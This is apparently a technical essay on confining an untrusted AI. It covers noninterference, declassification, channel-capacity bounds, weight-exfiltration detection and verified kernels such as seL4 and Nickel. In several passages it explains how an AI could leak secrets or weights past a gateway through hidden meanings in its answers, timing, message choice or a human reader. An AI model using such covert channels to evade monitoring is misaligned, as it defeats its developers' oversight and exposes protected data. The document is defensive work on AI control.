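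Rushby's main example was a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. Message bodies go through an encryption unit. Headers go through a separate component called the bypass, because the network must be able to read them to route the messages. The policy requires everything to take one of these two routes, and Rushby noted that specifying what the two components must do is a separate problem. Eggert and colleagues add that the side where messages originate may contain hidden malicious code, so the bypass has to check the structure and content of the headers. An AI's published results resemble those headers, since they must stay readable and an untrusted party writes them.

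*Using Architecture to Reason About Information Security* (Chong and van der Meyden, 2014) attaches a function to an arrow in the policy to limit what information may flow along it. For G → N, the function might reduce the AI's report to "test passed" or "test failed". The developer proves that the gateway computes this function and that the rest of the system respects the arrows. Together, the two proofs give a guarantee about the whole system.

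*Declassification* is the deliberate, permitted release of information from high to low. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands classify the rules for it by what the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. They place intransitive noninterference under "where". A system that controls one of these can still leak through another. In their example, a shop may record at most four digits of a credit card number for each purchase, but the rule doesn't specify who picks the digits. An attacker who asks for different digits at each purchase eventually learns the whole number. A limit on each message from an AI has the same weakness if the AI chooses the content and can send many messages.

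"When" rules may tie a release to an event, such as a payment or, in this case, a reviewer's approval. A developer might also want to close the gateway after an alarm, which changes the policy during the run. Eggert and van der Meyden (2016), in *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited*, extend TA-security to policies that change, and find that the definition must then specify what each domain may know about the current policy. If the AI's behaviour can trigger the alarm, the silence that follows may pass information to the network.

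### Who controls the release

*Robust declassification* addresses the "who" question by requiring that an attacker be unable to affect what the system releases or whether it releases anything. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic illustrate this in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* with a program that copies a secret z into a public variable if x is true. An attacker who can change x controls whether the release happens, and one who can change z, perhaps by copying another secret into it, controls what is released. If the attacker can change neither, the release is robust, though it still reveals z.

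The formal definition compares what an observer can learn under different attacks. Suppose two memories may hold different secrets, and under one attack the program finishes and the observer cannot tell them apart. The observer must then be unable to tell them apart under any other attack. An attacker who interferes therefore learns no more than one who only watches. Like much of this literature, the definition ignores leaks through timing and through programs that hang.

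A compiler can enforce robust declassification with labels that record how secret the data is and how far its source is trusted. It accepts a release only if the data is trusted and only trusted data influenced whether the program reached the release. The AI's text fails this test because it is secret and comes from the party the developer does not trust. Strictly applied, robust declassification forbids the gateway from releasing anything the AI wrote.

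Myers and colleagues recognised that many acceptable systems would fail too, and added an operation called *endorsement*, which lets a program declare that it will treat some untrusted data as trusted. A gateway that checks and then releases a message is endorsing it. The resulting weaker guarantee, *qualified robustness*, treats an endorsed value as though it could have been anything, as Sabelfeld and Sands explain, so it gives no assurance that the check before the endorsement was adequate.

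*Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) is stricter than earlier systems, which put no restriction on endorsing confidential information. Under its rules, data that is both secret and untrusted always satisfies noninterference, so the AI's text could never reach N. A developer who wants to publish that text has to give up this guarantee and rely on a check whose quality the theorem does not cover.

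### When the AI writes the text that the gateway judges

Such a check is hard to get right even if the gateway works perfectly. Most questions have many acceptable answers, and the AI's choice among them can carry a second meaning for a reader who knows what to look for. Each answer may be true, relevant and harmless, so a gateway that screens for forbidden content will approve all of them. Closer inspection helps only up to a point, because the second meaning depends on an understanding between the AI and the reader that the gateway doesn't have. The AI gains nothing from this if it has no such reader outside, but a developer can seldom rule one out, especially if copies of the same model run elsewhere.

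The more promising approaches reduce the AI's choices instead of interpreting them. Suppose G applies a fixed function f to the AI's text m and sends only f(m). If f(m) = f(m′), the network receives the same content whether the AI wrote m or m′. Sabelfeld and Sands describe "what" rules in the same way: such a rule divides the possible secrets into groups, and the observer must not be able to distinguish secrets in the same group. For example, a rule that releases only whether a number is odd or even has two groups. The fewer the groups, the less information a message can carry, an amount quantified in the next section.

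*Fixed message formats* keep the number of groups small. The gateway might accept only a form with a few fields, each with a short list of permitted values. This removes any choice of wording and is simple enough to verify. The AI still chooses among the values, and may be able to choose whether and when to send a form, so the developer also needs a limit on the number of forms and a schedule that the AI can't influence. The main drawback is that forms are less useful for complex output, such as a research paper, than for simple results, such as the verdict of a test.

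*Canonical re-encoding* allows richer messages. The gateway reads a message, discards the original, and writes the content out again in one standard form, so two files that hold the same table of numbers in different layouts come out identical. The method suits data with an exact meaning. Ordinary prose has no agreed standard form, and using a second language model to paraphrase the first would add a large, unverified program to the trusted base. Re-encoding also doesn't hide the AI's choice of content. If a theorem has many valid proofs, the output still shows which one the AI picked.

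*Recomputing the output* goes further when a task has only one right answer. A trusted program computes the answer, and the gateway releases that result instead of the AI's. The release is robust if the trusted program uses nothing from the AI and the AI cannot decide when the program runs, but then the AI contributes nothing to the answer. It is more useful to have the AI find a proof and a small trusted program check it, after which the gateway announces only that the theorem holds. The announcement doesn't reveal which proof the AI chose, though the AI can still influence whether it appears by withholding a proof. Running a second copy of the same AI and comparing the outputs is weaker, since both copies may make the same suspicious choice.

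*Human review* is the most flexible response, but probably the weakest against hidden meaning. A reviewer can notice that a message reveals a password or makes no sense in context, which a format check might miss. But a text with a second meaning is assumed to read like an ordinary good answer. In the terms of Myers and colleagues, the reviewer's approval is an endorsement, and the theorem treats the approved text as though it could have been anything. Review is more credible when it comes after a fixed format or re-encoding, because the reviewer then judges a short message with few possible variations.

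### The reader at the terminal

Information can also get out through the person who reads the answers at T, even if the developer removes G → N again. That person might retype an answer elsewhere or run a program from it on a computer with internet access, possibly without knowing that the answer carries anything besides its plain meaning.

To represent this, the developer could add the person to the model as a sixth domain, P, with the arrows T → P and P → N. Information may now pass from A to N through G, T and P, so plain noninterference for the network no longer describes the whole arrangement. Intransitive noninterference still describes it, and would guarantee that anything the AI sends by this route passes first through the gateway and then through a person. But nobody can verify P as they would a small program, and the AI may influence P's decisions through its answers.

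A strict gateway to the network therefore achieves little if the AI can write free text to someone who will post it online. The developer can restrict answers to T as tightly as messages to N, but this makes the AI less useful. Alternatively, the developer can control what people carry out of the room, but no proof about the machines covers this.

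## How many bits a channel can carry

If a developer cannot remove a leak, setting an upper limit on its size may be enough. This requires a unit of measurement, and information theory has had one, the bit, since the 1940s.

### Capacity and mutual information

Let X be what the AI chooses to send, or a secret it holds, and let Y be what the network observes. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, measured uncertainty about X by its *entropy*:

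H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values x, and p(x) is the probability of each. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a random 256-bit key has an entropy of 256 bits. *Mutual information* is the average amount by which observing Y reduces the uncertainty about X:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the average entropy that remains after the observer has seen Y. The result depends on how often the sender uses each value of X, and a cooperating sender will pick whichever frequencies carry the most. Capacity is therefore the maximum over all of them:

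C = max I(X; Y), over all distributions p(x)

Shannon proved that some code transmits reliably at any rate below C, and that no code does so above it.

### Counting the possible outputs

For many gateways, a developer can bound the capacity by counting the possible outputs. If a component is deterministic, its input X determines its output Y, so the mutual information between them equals the entropy H(Y). With at most k possible outputs, that entropy is at most log₂ k, which it reaches when there are k equally likely outputs. The component therefore leaks at most log₂ k bits per use, whatever input the AI gives it.

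*Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) gives the exact capacity of a deterministic program as the logarithm of the number of groups into which its outputs divide the possible secrets. A form with three fields, each with four permitted values, can be filled in 4³ = 64 ways, so it carries at most 6 bits.

A series of n yes-or-no answers has 2ⁿ possible outcomes, so it leaks at most n bits. This holds even if each question depends on earlier answers, as long as the AI doesn't choose the questions. But the count of outcomes must include everything observable from the network. If the AI may also decline to answer, each question has three outcomes and can leak up to log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58.

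### Rare but complete leaks

Mutual information is an average, so it can hide a small chance of a very large leak. The computer scientist Geoffrey Smith made this criticism in 2009 using two programs, which *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) analyzes for a random 64-bit secret. The first program outputs the whole secret if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise outputs 1. The second always outputs the last nine bits.

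| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | about 8.2 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of then guessing the secret in one try | about 1 in 8 | 1 in 2⁵⁵ |
| Min-entropy leakage | about 61 bits | 9 bits |

By mutual information the second program is slightly worse, although the first gives away the entire secret one time in eight. Smith proposed measuring the chance of a correct guess instead. Before seeing any output, an observer's best guess succeeds with probability V(X) = max p(x), the probability of the likeliest value. After seeing the output, the average chance of success is

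V(X | Y) = Σ_y max_x p(x) p(y | x)

*Min-entropy leakage* is the logarithm of the improvement:

L = log₂ ( V(X | Y) / V(X) )

Mutual information suits a long message sent over many uses of a channel, which is the case Shannon's theorem covers. According to *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019), it is the wrong measure when the observer receives only one output or a few. Min-entropy is the better measure when a single correct guess is enough to cause harm. Suppose a gateway fails one time in a million and then releases a 256-bit key. Measured by mutual information, the leak is only 0.000256 bits, but the min-entropy leakage is about 236 bits.

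Min-entropy can mislead too. By this measure, a program that reveals whether a random 64-bit secret equals one particular number leaks exactly 1 bit, the same as a program that reveals the secret's last bit. But the first program will almost always output "no", which gives the observer almost no information. Both measures also depend on how likely each secret was beforehand. If the secret is never a multiple of 8, Smith's first program reveals nothing.

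Counting outputs avoids most of these difficulties. In the formula for V(X | Y), none of the k terms can exceed V(X), so the min-entropy leakage is also at most log₂ k. Therefore, if an observer on the network can see at most b bits, seeing them multiplies the observer's chance of guessing any secret by at most 2ᵇ.

### Weights, keys and a single web page

Whether a limit is strict enough depends on the size of what it protects. The weights of a large AI model might take up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. An encryption key often has 256. If an AI may request one live web page out of a million, its choice reveals up to log₂ 1,000,000 bits, or about 20, to whoever sees the request. (Stored copies avoid this, because the AI then has no need to ask the network for anything.)

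| What gets out | Size in bits | At 0.1 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One terabyte of weights | 8 × 10¹² | 2.5 million years | 250,000 years | 2,500 years |
| A 256-bit key | 256 | 43 minutes | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| A choice among a million pages | 20 | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

Rate limits therefore protect weights far better than they protect keys or short signals. If 10,000 servers each leaked a different part of the model at 1 bit per second, stealing the weights would still take about 25 years. At 100 bits per second each, it would take about three months, so the limit has to apply to the servers' combined rate.

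No practical rate limit can prevent a 20-bit message from leaking. A prearranged signal, such as a yes or no answer to a question that the AI and an outside reader both know, needs only one bit.

### The Orange Book's thresholds

The best-known numerical limits come from the *Orange Book*, the criteria for trusted computers that the US Department of Defense adopted in 1985. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* calls a rate above 100 bits per second high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It tolerates some leakage for the sake of performance, and describes channels below 1 bit per second as "acceptable in most application environments". Wherever possible, a system should be able to record the use of channels that may exceed 1 bit in ten seconds.

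The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) said the two lower limits, 0.1 and 1 bit per second, were "not justified based on any specific policy". It argued that the right limit depends on what the system handles, and compared two cases.

In one example, a system processes up to 10,000 satellite images of about 2 million bits each. A covert channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak fewer than 0.2% of them in an hour, and the Center considered that threat negligible. In another, a system generates 64-bit keys that stay in use for about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, so the Center suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which the key would expire before all of it leaked.

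An AI sender looks much more like the second case because it can choose a short message and may run for weeks. At 0.1 bits per second, the Orange Book's threshold for recording a channel's use, an AI could send about 259,000 bits in 30 days, enough for a thousand 256-bit keys. The thresholds also apply to each channel separately. The Center advised analysts to add up the rates of channels that a sender can use in parallel, but the Orange Book did not require it.

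Recording the use of a channel is a weak substitute for closing it. The Orange Book required systems to be able to keep such records, but did not require anyone to keep them. The Center also warned that senders can encrypt their messages, so the records usually won't show what got out. For an AI that might be signalling, the old bandwidth thresholds are useful for protecting weights but much too high to stop short messages.

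### Noise, delay and batching

Noise lowers capacity because the sender must spend part of each message on correcting errors. If a yes-or-no signal arrives wrong with probability e, its capacity in bits per use is

C = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

If one bit in ten arrives wrong, a channel can still carry 0.53 bits of information per bit sent. If one in four is wrong, it can carry 0.19. The capacity reaches zero only if exactly half the bits are wrong. The National Computer Security Center reported that other programs on a busy machine can cut a channel's rate by up to about 75%. It told analysts to ignore this reduction when they calculate the maximum rate, because the other programs may be idle. Even if the rate were always cut by 75%, a key that takes about 4 minutes to steal at 1 bit per second would take only about 17 minutes.

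Delay helps only if it makes the sender use the channel less often. Holding every message for an hour postpones the leak by an hour and leaves the rate unchanged, whereas making the AI wait an hour between messages limits the rate. When signals take different lengths of time, the capacity in bits per second depends on N(t), the number of different messages that fit into t seconds:

C = lim (log₂ N(t)) / t, as t grows without limit

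Suppose one signal takes 1 second and another takes 2, and let N(t) be the number of different messages that take t seconds. Every message starts with one signal or the other, so N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2). N(t) grows by a factor of about 1.618 each second, so the capacity is log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits per second. A simpler estimate, which assumes the sender uses both signals equally often, gives 0.67. The Center preferred the first method because it always finds the maximum. That method gave capacities of 47.63 and 0.512 bits per second for two channels in the Secure Xenix operating system.

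*Batching* means that the gateway collects messages and releases them together at fixed times. This removes the information in their timing, and sorting the messages by a fixed rule also removes the information in their order. Suppose the AI must send one yes-or-no answer each hour. If it can choose the second at which the answer goes out, it has 2 × 3,600 possible signals, which carry up to 12.8 bits. Releasing every answer on the hour leaves only 1 bit. Ten different messages can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, so sorting them removes up to 21.8 bits. The gateway must also send the same number of messages every time, filling empty places with dummies, because otherwise the number of messages would carry information.

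### Why the total needs a cap

A sender can defeat any of these measures by waiting. Even at 0.002 bits per second, a 256-bit key gets out in about 36 hours, so the limit doesn't protect a key that remains valid for a year. At one bit a day, the AI could identify one page among a million to a receiver in under three weeks.

A rate can also be the wrong quantity to measure. Some channels, called *transient* channels, release a fixed amount of information and then stop working. The formula for C averages over unlimited time, so their capacity is zero bits per second, however much they release. The Center warned that they become a real threat when they can leak a large volume.

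The remedy is to cap the total number of bits released. A gateway that sends one of four values once a day for 90 days, on a schedule the AI cannot alter, can release at most 180 bits. Under a cap of 20 bits, an observer's chance of guessing a random 256-bit key would rise from 2⁻²⁵⁶ to at most 2⁻²³⁶, so the key would stay safe. The cap has to cover every copy of the AI and every restart, since a thousand copies with 20 bits each could release 20,000 bits. A short signal could still fit within 20 bits, so to prevent such signals the developer has to rely on ensuring that none of the AI's choices affect anything observable from the network.

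### Limits on outbound traffic

AI companies have begun to use the size of model weights as a defence. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections with its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists controls on outbound bandwidth among its measures against the theft of weights. These controls limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, and security systems can block traffic when unusual volumes suggest a theft.

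Anthropic called the controls preliminary and gave no figure for the limit. It expected eventually to make the limit low enough that even thieves who had broken into much of its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before anyone noticed. In October 2026, Anthropic reported building a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security practices.

The arithmetic supports using bandwidth limits this way, but a company with many customers cannot set them very low, because it has to send those customers its models' answers. A provider that sends out a terabyte of text a day transmits about 93 million bits per second. To limit leakage further, it has to determine how much hidden information that text could carry.

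### Replaying a model's answers

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has taken control of the servers that run a language model. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program called a sampler picks one using numbers generated from a starting value called a *seed*. The attacker could make the servers pick tokens that encode the model's weights while the text still reads normally.

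The defence relies on the seed determining nearly every choice of token. The provider records each prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server then works out which tokens the sampler should have picked for a random selection of these records. Checking is more efficient than generating the text because the server can examine every position of a finished answer at once.

The two computations don't always agree, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. In the experiments, rounding left the choice open for only about 2% of tokens. The checker therefore accepts any token that honest rounding could plausibly have produced. If it accepts |Aₜ| different tokens at position t, the most that an attacker can hide in accepted tokens is

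Σ_t log₂ |Aₜ| bits

The counting bound also applies to each token. If the checker accepts only one token at a given position, the attacker can hide log₂ 1 = 0 bits there.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four openly available models, with 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. On a model with 30 billion parameters, they calculated that an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the traffic for hidden data. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper reports the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

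This is a substantial gain for weights, which may be out of date after 200 days, but it does little for keys. Half a percent of a terabyte is 5 gigabytes, so the bound still allows more than 150 million 256-bit keys through each day.

The method also lacked a way to combine weak evidence from many answers, which matters against a patient attacker. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, added a running score that rises when mismatches are more frequent than in normal traffic. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm stays below 1%, however long monitoring lasts, provided normal traffic still resembles the traffic used to calibrate it.

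In their tests, the score detected every simulated attacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Some attackers who knew the seed and leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for all 250 answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues concluded that such low rates may slow the theft of weights enough but do not protect small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a 256-bit key would take about 8,500 tokens, roughly the length of a long article.

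Both methods check whether a server's output differs from what the model would have produced if run honestly. They cannot detect a message that the AI itself puts into its answer, because the trusted server runs the same model on the same prompt with the same seed and gets the same words. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude the case where a model reveals its own weights as intended behaviour, and they assume the attacker has no side channels such as timing.

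## Proofs about operating system kernels

A gateway can control what leaves the AI only if the AI has no other way to reach the network. When several domains run on one machine, the *kernel*, the part of the operating system with full control of the hardware, is responsible for keeping them apart.

The obvious alternative is to give each domain its own computer and run a cable between two computers only where the policy allows information to flow. In 1981 Rushby proposed a *separation kernel*, software that makes a single machine behave like this set of computers. Each domain gets its own memory and a share of the processor's time, and information passes between domains only through connections that the designer has named, which take the place of the cables. To verify such a kernel, Rushby suggested cutting all the named connections in the model and proving that the domains are then isolated.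 If information can still pass between domains, the kernel has a connection that the designer did not name.

A kernel has to be small for verification to be practical. Heiser (2026) writes in *seL4* that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, and that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines.

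### Leaks in the interface itself

Programs request services from a kernel through *system calls*. The kernel's interface is the list of these calls, with what each one does and returns. Some leaks are part of the interface's definition, like the shared counter that gives out consecutive numbers. Even a correct implementation of that counter leaks, so it makes sense to check the interface before the code.

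ARINC 653, an industrial standard for aircraft operating systems, divides a computer into domains, which it calls partitions, and fixes at start-up which of them may send messages to which. Although its communication interface has only 14 operations, researchers found three covert channels in it. Some operations did not check whether the caller had permission. New objects got their identifiers from a pool that all the domains shared, which is the same flaw as in the counter. Some error codes depended on information the caller was not supposed to have. In general, an error message that distinguishes "does not exist" from "exists, but you may not see it" reveals a fact about another domain to the caller.

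Systems with *floating labels* have a subtler problem, which is that the labels themselves can leak information. When a program receives secret data, such a system automatically raises the program's label so that the program cannot pass the data to anyone with a lower label. High can therefore change the label, and if low can notice the change from what the program is still allowed to do, high can use it to signal. Asbestos, a research operating system, had covert channels through which programs could leak data quickly. HiStar, a later system, closed the one that came from automatic label changes by requiring programs to request every change.

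Krohn and Tromer wrote a proof of noninterference by hand for Flume, which added labels to Linux. The proof covers an abstract model of processes that exchange messages, and only one assignment of labels. In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues pointed out in *seL4* that no proof connects this model to the system people run, which includes the whole Linux kernel. The Flume proof is evidence that the design is sound, but a bug anywhere in Linux could still let data out.

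### Nickel: let a solver look for the leak

Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues built Nickel to find such leaks automatically. Its definition of noninterference adapts Rushby's intransitive version to operating systems. In Rushby's model, the action alone determines which domain performs it, but a real kernel has to look up which program is running, because a system call looks the same whoever makes it. Nickel therefore uses dom(a, s), which depends on the state s as well as the action a. It also replaces the single purged run with a set of runs, each made by deleting any selection of the actions that may not influence the observer from the full run. The observer must get the same output in every case.

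The developer writes the policy and a specification of each call. To help with the proof, the developer also defines which states look alike to each domain and supplies an *invariant*, a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. Nickel turns the unwinding conditions into logical formulas and gives them to Z3, an automatic solver, which searches for states and an action that violate one of them. If Z3 proves that none exist, the interface satisfies noninterference. If it finds a violation, Nickel reports the call, its arguments, the states involved and the condition that failed.

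The counterexample helps the developer decide whether to redesign the interface or correct one of the two aids. Nobody has to trust the aids, because a bad choice can only make the check fail. Once the interface passes, Nickel compares the C code with the specification. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues proved that if the code and the specification always give the same outputs, the code also satisfies noninterference.

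They used this cycle to design NiStar, a kernel with labels modelled on HiStar's. In HiStar, a program could delete an object that it had no right to change, and anyone allowed to read the object could notice that it was gone. NiStar lets a program delete only what it may write to. It also replaces the usual scheduler, the part of a kernel that decides which program runs next, because a scheduler that shares time evenly among programs reveals how many there are. In NiStar, programs own time slots as they own memory, and a program can assign a slot only if the labels permit the resulting flow of information.

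In an experiment comparing the two schedulers, one process recorded how many time slots passed between its own turns while another repeatedly started and killed 30 processes. The gaps changed with the other process's activity under the even-sharing scheduler but stayed constant under NiStar's. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues also added several known kinds of leak to NiStar's specification, and Nickel found a counterexample for each.

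| | NiStar | NiKOS | ARINC 653 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Kernel with labels | Small kernel that isolates processes | Communication interface for avionics |
| Operations | 46 | 7 | 14 |
| Lines in the policy | 26 | 14 | 33 |
| Lines in the interface specification | 714 | 82 | 240 |
| Lines of code implementing the interface | 3,155 | 343 | None |
| One person's time to specify and verify | 6 weeks | 2 weeks | 1 week |
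| Solver's running time | 72 minutes | 7 seconds | 8 seconds |

Nickel found the three known covert channels in ARINC 653, and the check succeeded after the researchers fixed them. The proof work for NiStar took six weeks, far less than the about six months that several researchers spent writing the kernel.

This speed comes with limitations. The solver needs a finite interface, so NiStar allocates memory in fixed-size pages. Nickel assumes a single processor that finishes each call before starting another, and it cannot verify programs that run at the same time. Its proofs do not cover the code that starts the kernel or hardware effects such as timing. Users also have to trust Z3 and Nickel's checker.

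### What the seL4 theorem states

The proof for seL4 is far more laborious and covers a more general kernel. seL4 is a microkernel that can act as a separation kernel when configured correctly. Programs inside a domain can still create threads, allocate memory and even run a version of Linux. Murray and colleagues proved their theorem for the 8,830 lines of C that make up seL4. Earlier separation kernels had proofs too, but the machine-checked proof for INTEGRITY-178B, a commercial system, covers a handwritten model, and only a careful informal argument connects that model to the code.

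The proof assumes that all software running on top of the kernel is malicious and works together, and that the attacker knows the entire system's code and configuration, but not the private contents of other domains. These assumptions suit an AI that may be trying to signal, because they allow for a sender that leaks information deliberately.

The flow policy is derived from access rights. In seL4, a program can use an object only if it holds a *capability*, an unforgeable token that specifies what the program may do with the object. Murray and colleagues worked out everything each domain could learn about, either by reading it directly or because the kernel might reveal it in response to a call. Domain u may influence domain v if u's rights let it change anything that v can learn about. The scheduler is also a domain, and it may influence all the others, but none of them may influence it,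 since otherwise it could relay information from any domain to any other.

The property they proved is called *nonleakage*. Write s ~ᵤ t if everything that u can learn about is the same in states s and t. Let sources(n, s, u) be the set of domains that may pass information to u, directly or through others, during n steps from s. Nonleakage requires the following for every number of steps n, every domain u and all states s and t that the system can reach:

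if s ~ t for the scheduler and for every domain in sources(n, s, u), then s′ ~ᵤ t′

Here s′ and t′ are any states the system can reach from s and t in n steps. In the running example, if two states differ only in the contents of the AI's memory, and the AI may not influence the network's domain even indirectly, then the two states must be indistinguishable to that domain, however long the system runs.

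Unlike Rushby's, this definition deletes no actions. seL4 runs the domains in a fixed order for fixed periods, so the definition can let every domain have access to the number of turns the others have had. The AI cannot change that number, so it reveals nothing about what the AI did with its turns.

The model also merges everything a domain does between two timer ticks into a single step. Otherwise, the model would include a count of how far a long system call had got, and that count could depend on secret data. Murray and colleagues justify the merging by noting that no other domain can observe anything until its own turn.

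### From the specification to the C code

The proof works on an *abstract specification*, 4,970 lines in the language of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which describe what each call does without the details of the C code. An earlier proof had shown that the C code does only what this specification permits. For any starting state s and sequence of transitions α:

execution(C code, s, α) ⊆ execution(specification, s, α)

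Each side is the set of states that can result. Refinement preserves nonleakage, so the theorem also holds for the code. Murray and colleagues estimated that relying on refinement saved them about nine-tenths of the work.

The proof for the specification uses a condition on single steps that is equivalent to nonleakage. What a domain u can see after a step may depend only on what u and the scheduler could see before it and, if the policy lets the running domain influence u, on what the running domain could see. If the running domain may not influence u, an earlier proof about seL4 showed that it cannot change anything u sees. If it may, the prover must show that the kernel reads only what it may reveal.

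One-way messages were among the hardest cases. To deliver a message, the kernel has to examine the receiver's side, and the sender must not learn anything from the result. Murray and colleagues considered every state the receiving end might be in and proved that the sender sees the same thing in all of them. In the running example, the import station can therefore notify the AI of a delivery without learning whether the AI was waiting for it.

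The proof exposed several channels, including some that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The team removed some by making the specification more exact, and most of the others by restricting how people may set the system up:

- *Deletion.* seL4 destroys an object when its last capability disappears, so the effect of deleting a capability depends on whether another domain holds one too. The required set-up keeps a spare copy of every capability that crosses between domains in a place no domain can reach. Connections between domains are therefore permanent.
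- *Interrupts.* These are signals with which devices demand attention, and the kernel doesn't isolate one domain's from another's. Only the timer's may be on, so the programs that operate other devices have to check them regularly.
- *Two-way messages.* Some calls make the sender wait for the receiver, which gives the sender information. The policy must show an arrow in each direction wherever two domains use them.
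- *Direct memory access.* Many devices can read and write memory without going through the processor. The proof assumes that this is off.

A start-up program with complete authority creates the domains and their connections, and then has to destroy itself. The theorem applies from that moment.

The team barely changed the kernel's code, adding only the fixed schedule and one small change to simplify the proof. The project took 21 months and about 51 person-months of work: 2 on the scheduler, 23 on removing open choices from the specification, and 26 on the information-flow proof itself, which has 27,756 lines. The earlier correctness proof took far more work. Murray and colleagues estimate about 25 person-years, and Heiser estimates 11, not counting tools that other projects could reuse.

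### What the theorem leaves out

The 2013 proof assumes that the compiler and linker translate the C code correctly, that the hardware matches its model, that 450 lines of assembly code are correct, and that the boot code leaves the kernel in a proper starting state. It covers only single-core machines. The theorem does not cover some ways of passing information even if all these assumptions hold, while others are open only if an assumption fails.

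| What could carry information | Why the theorem does not exclude it |
|---|---|
| Caches and other hardware whose speed depends on who used it last | The model has no fine-grained time |
| A call made just before a turn ends, which delays the next domain | The model has no fine-grained time |
| Registers that the kernel neither reads nor clears | The model does not contain them |
| A device that two domains can both reach | The proof assumes that the configuration prevents this |
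| A device that writes to memory directly | The proof assumes that this is off |
| The schedule, the time, and the existence of other domains | The definition lets every domain know them |

The last row is harmless here because the AI cannot alter any of these things. Timing is the serious omission. Murray and colleagues described ways to reduce timing channels, such as refusing system calls near the end of a turn, but doubted that anyone could fully remove them on ordinary modern hardware.

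### Newer processors, more cores and the cloud

Each processor family needs its own proof. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists the combinations of processor and settings that have one, and how much has been proved varies widely among them.

| Processor family | C code matches specification | Confidentiality | Compiled code matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, 2013 | Yes |
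| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes, 2021 | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | Not listed |

The newest confidentiality proof for seL4 covers 64-bit Arm. Proofcraft finished it in 2026, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. This version of the kernel can run virtual machines, and part of their state may stay in physical registers when the kernel switches to another program, so the proof needed new techniques, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026). Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists proofs about the compiled code only for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V, so users of 64-bit Arm still have to trust the compiler. seL4 does not yet have a confidentiality proof for x86, the processor family found in most servers.

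All these proofs are for a single core. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, July 2026) still lists multicore verification as in progress, and also lists unverified start-up code and a simplified cache model. The multicore work uses a *multikernel*, in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel. seL4 also has an ordinary multicore version, but its developers don't expect it to satisfy intransitive noninterference.

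These limits matter a great deal for the AI itself, because large models run on many processors at once and on accelerators that depend on direct memory access. None of the verified configurations covers the hardware that restricts such access. Today, a verified kernel is much more realistic for a small import station or gateway than for the model.

Cloud companies need to separate customers who share a machine, and at least one now uses proof to do it. In December 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) announced a verified component for the Graviton5 servers of Amazon Web Services (AWS). This small program sits beneath the *hypervisor*, the software that runs virtual machines, and controls which memory each virtual machine can reach, so the hypervisor cannot break the separation.

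How well such a proof protects against a covert sender depends on the property it establishes. *Memory isolation* means that no domain can read or change another's memory. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues had proved this for an earlier kernel, Hyperkernel, but found that it did not rule out covert channels through system calls. For instance, a program can signal by using up a shared resource, without another domain reading its memory. This limitation was one reason they built Nickel.

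The confidentiality theorem for the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine seems to be stronger than AWS's description for customers. That description defines confidentiality as a guarantee that nobody without authorisation can read a virtual machine's private data, which sounds like memory isolation. PLDI's *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026) describes the theorem as a noninterference-style property, under which a virtual machine's state stays secret from an observer that the proof defines. Anyone who wanted to use it to confine an AI would have to check that the definition of the observer includes everything a receiver could see.

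### Whether the fine print voids the proof

Murray and colleagues gave three reasons why attackers have broken systems with published security proofs: an error in the proof, unrealistic assumptions, or a property that meant less than people thought. A proof assistant makes the first very unlikely. Sceptics concentrate on the other two, and question how much of a kernel proof applies to a real computer when it leaves out the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware, the boot code and timing.

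Recent bugs give this objection some support. *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (seL4 Foundation, July 2026) describes two faults that affected verified configurations. On some 32-bit Arm systems, a program with enough rights could crash the whole machine with a cache operation. On Arm processors that run virtual machines, the kernel mishandled one register when it switched between programs, so one program could overwrite a value belonging to another. In 2013, Murray and colleagues used a register that the kernel fails to clear as their example of a channel the proof would miss.

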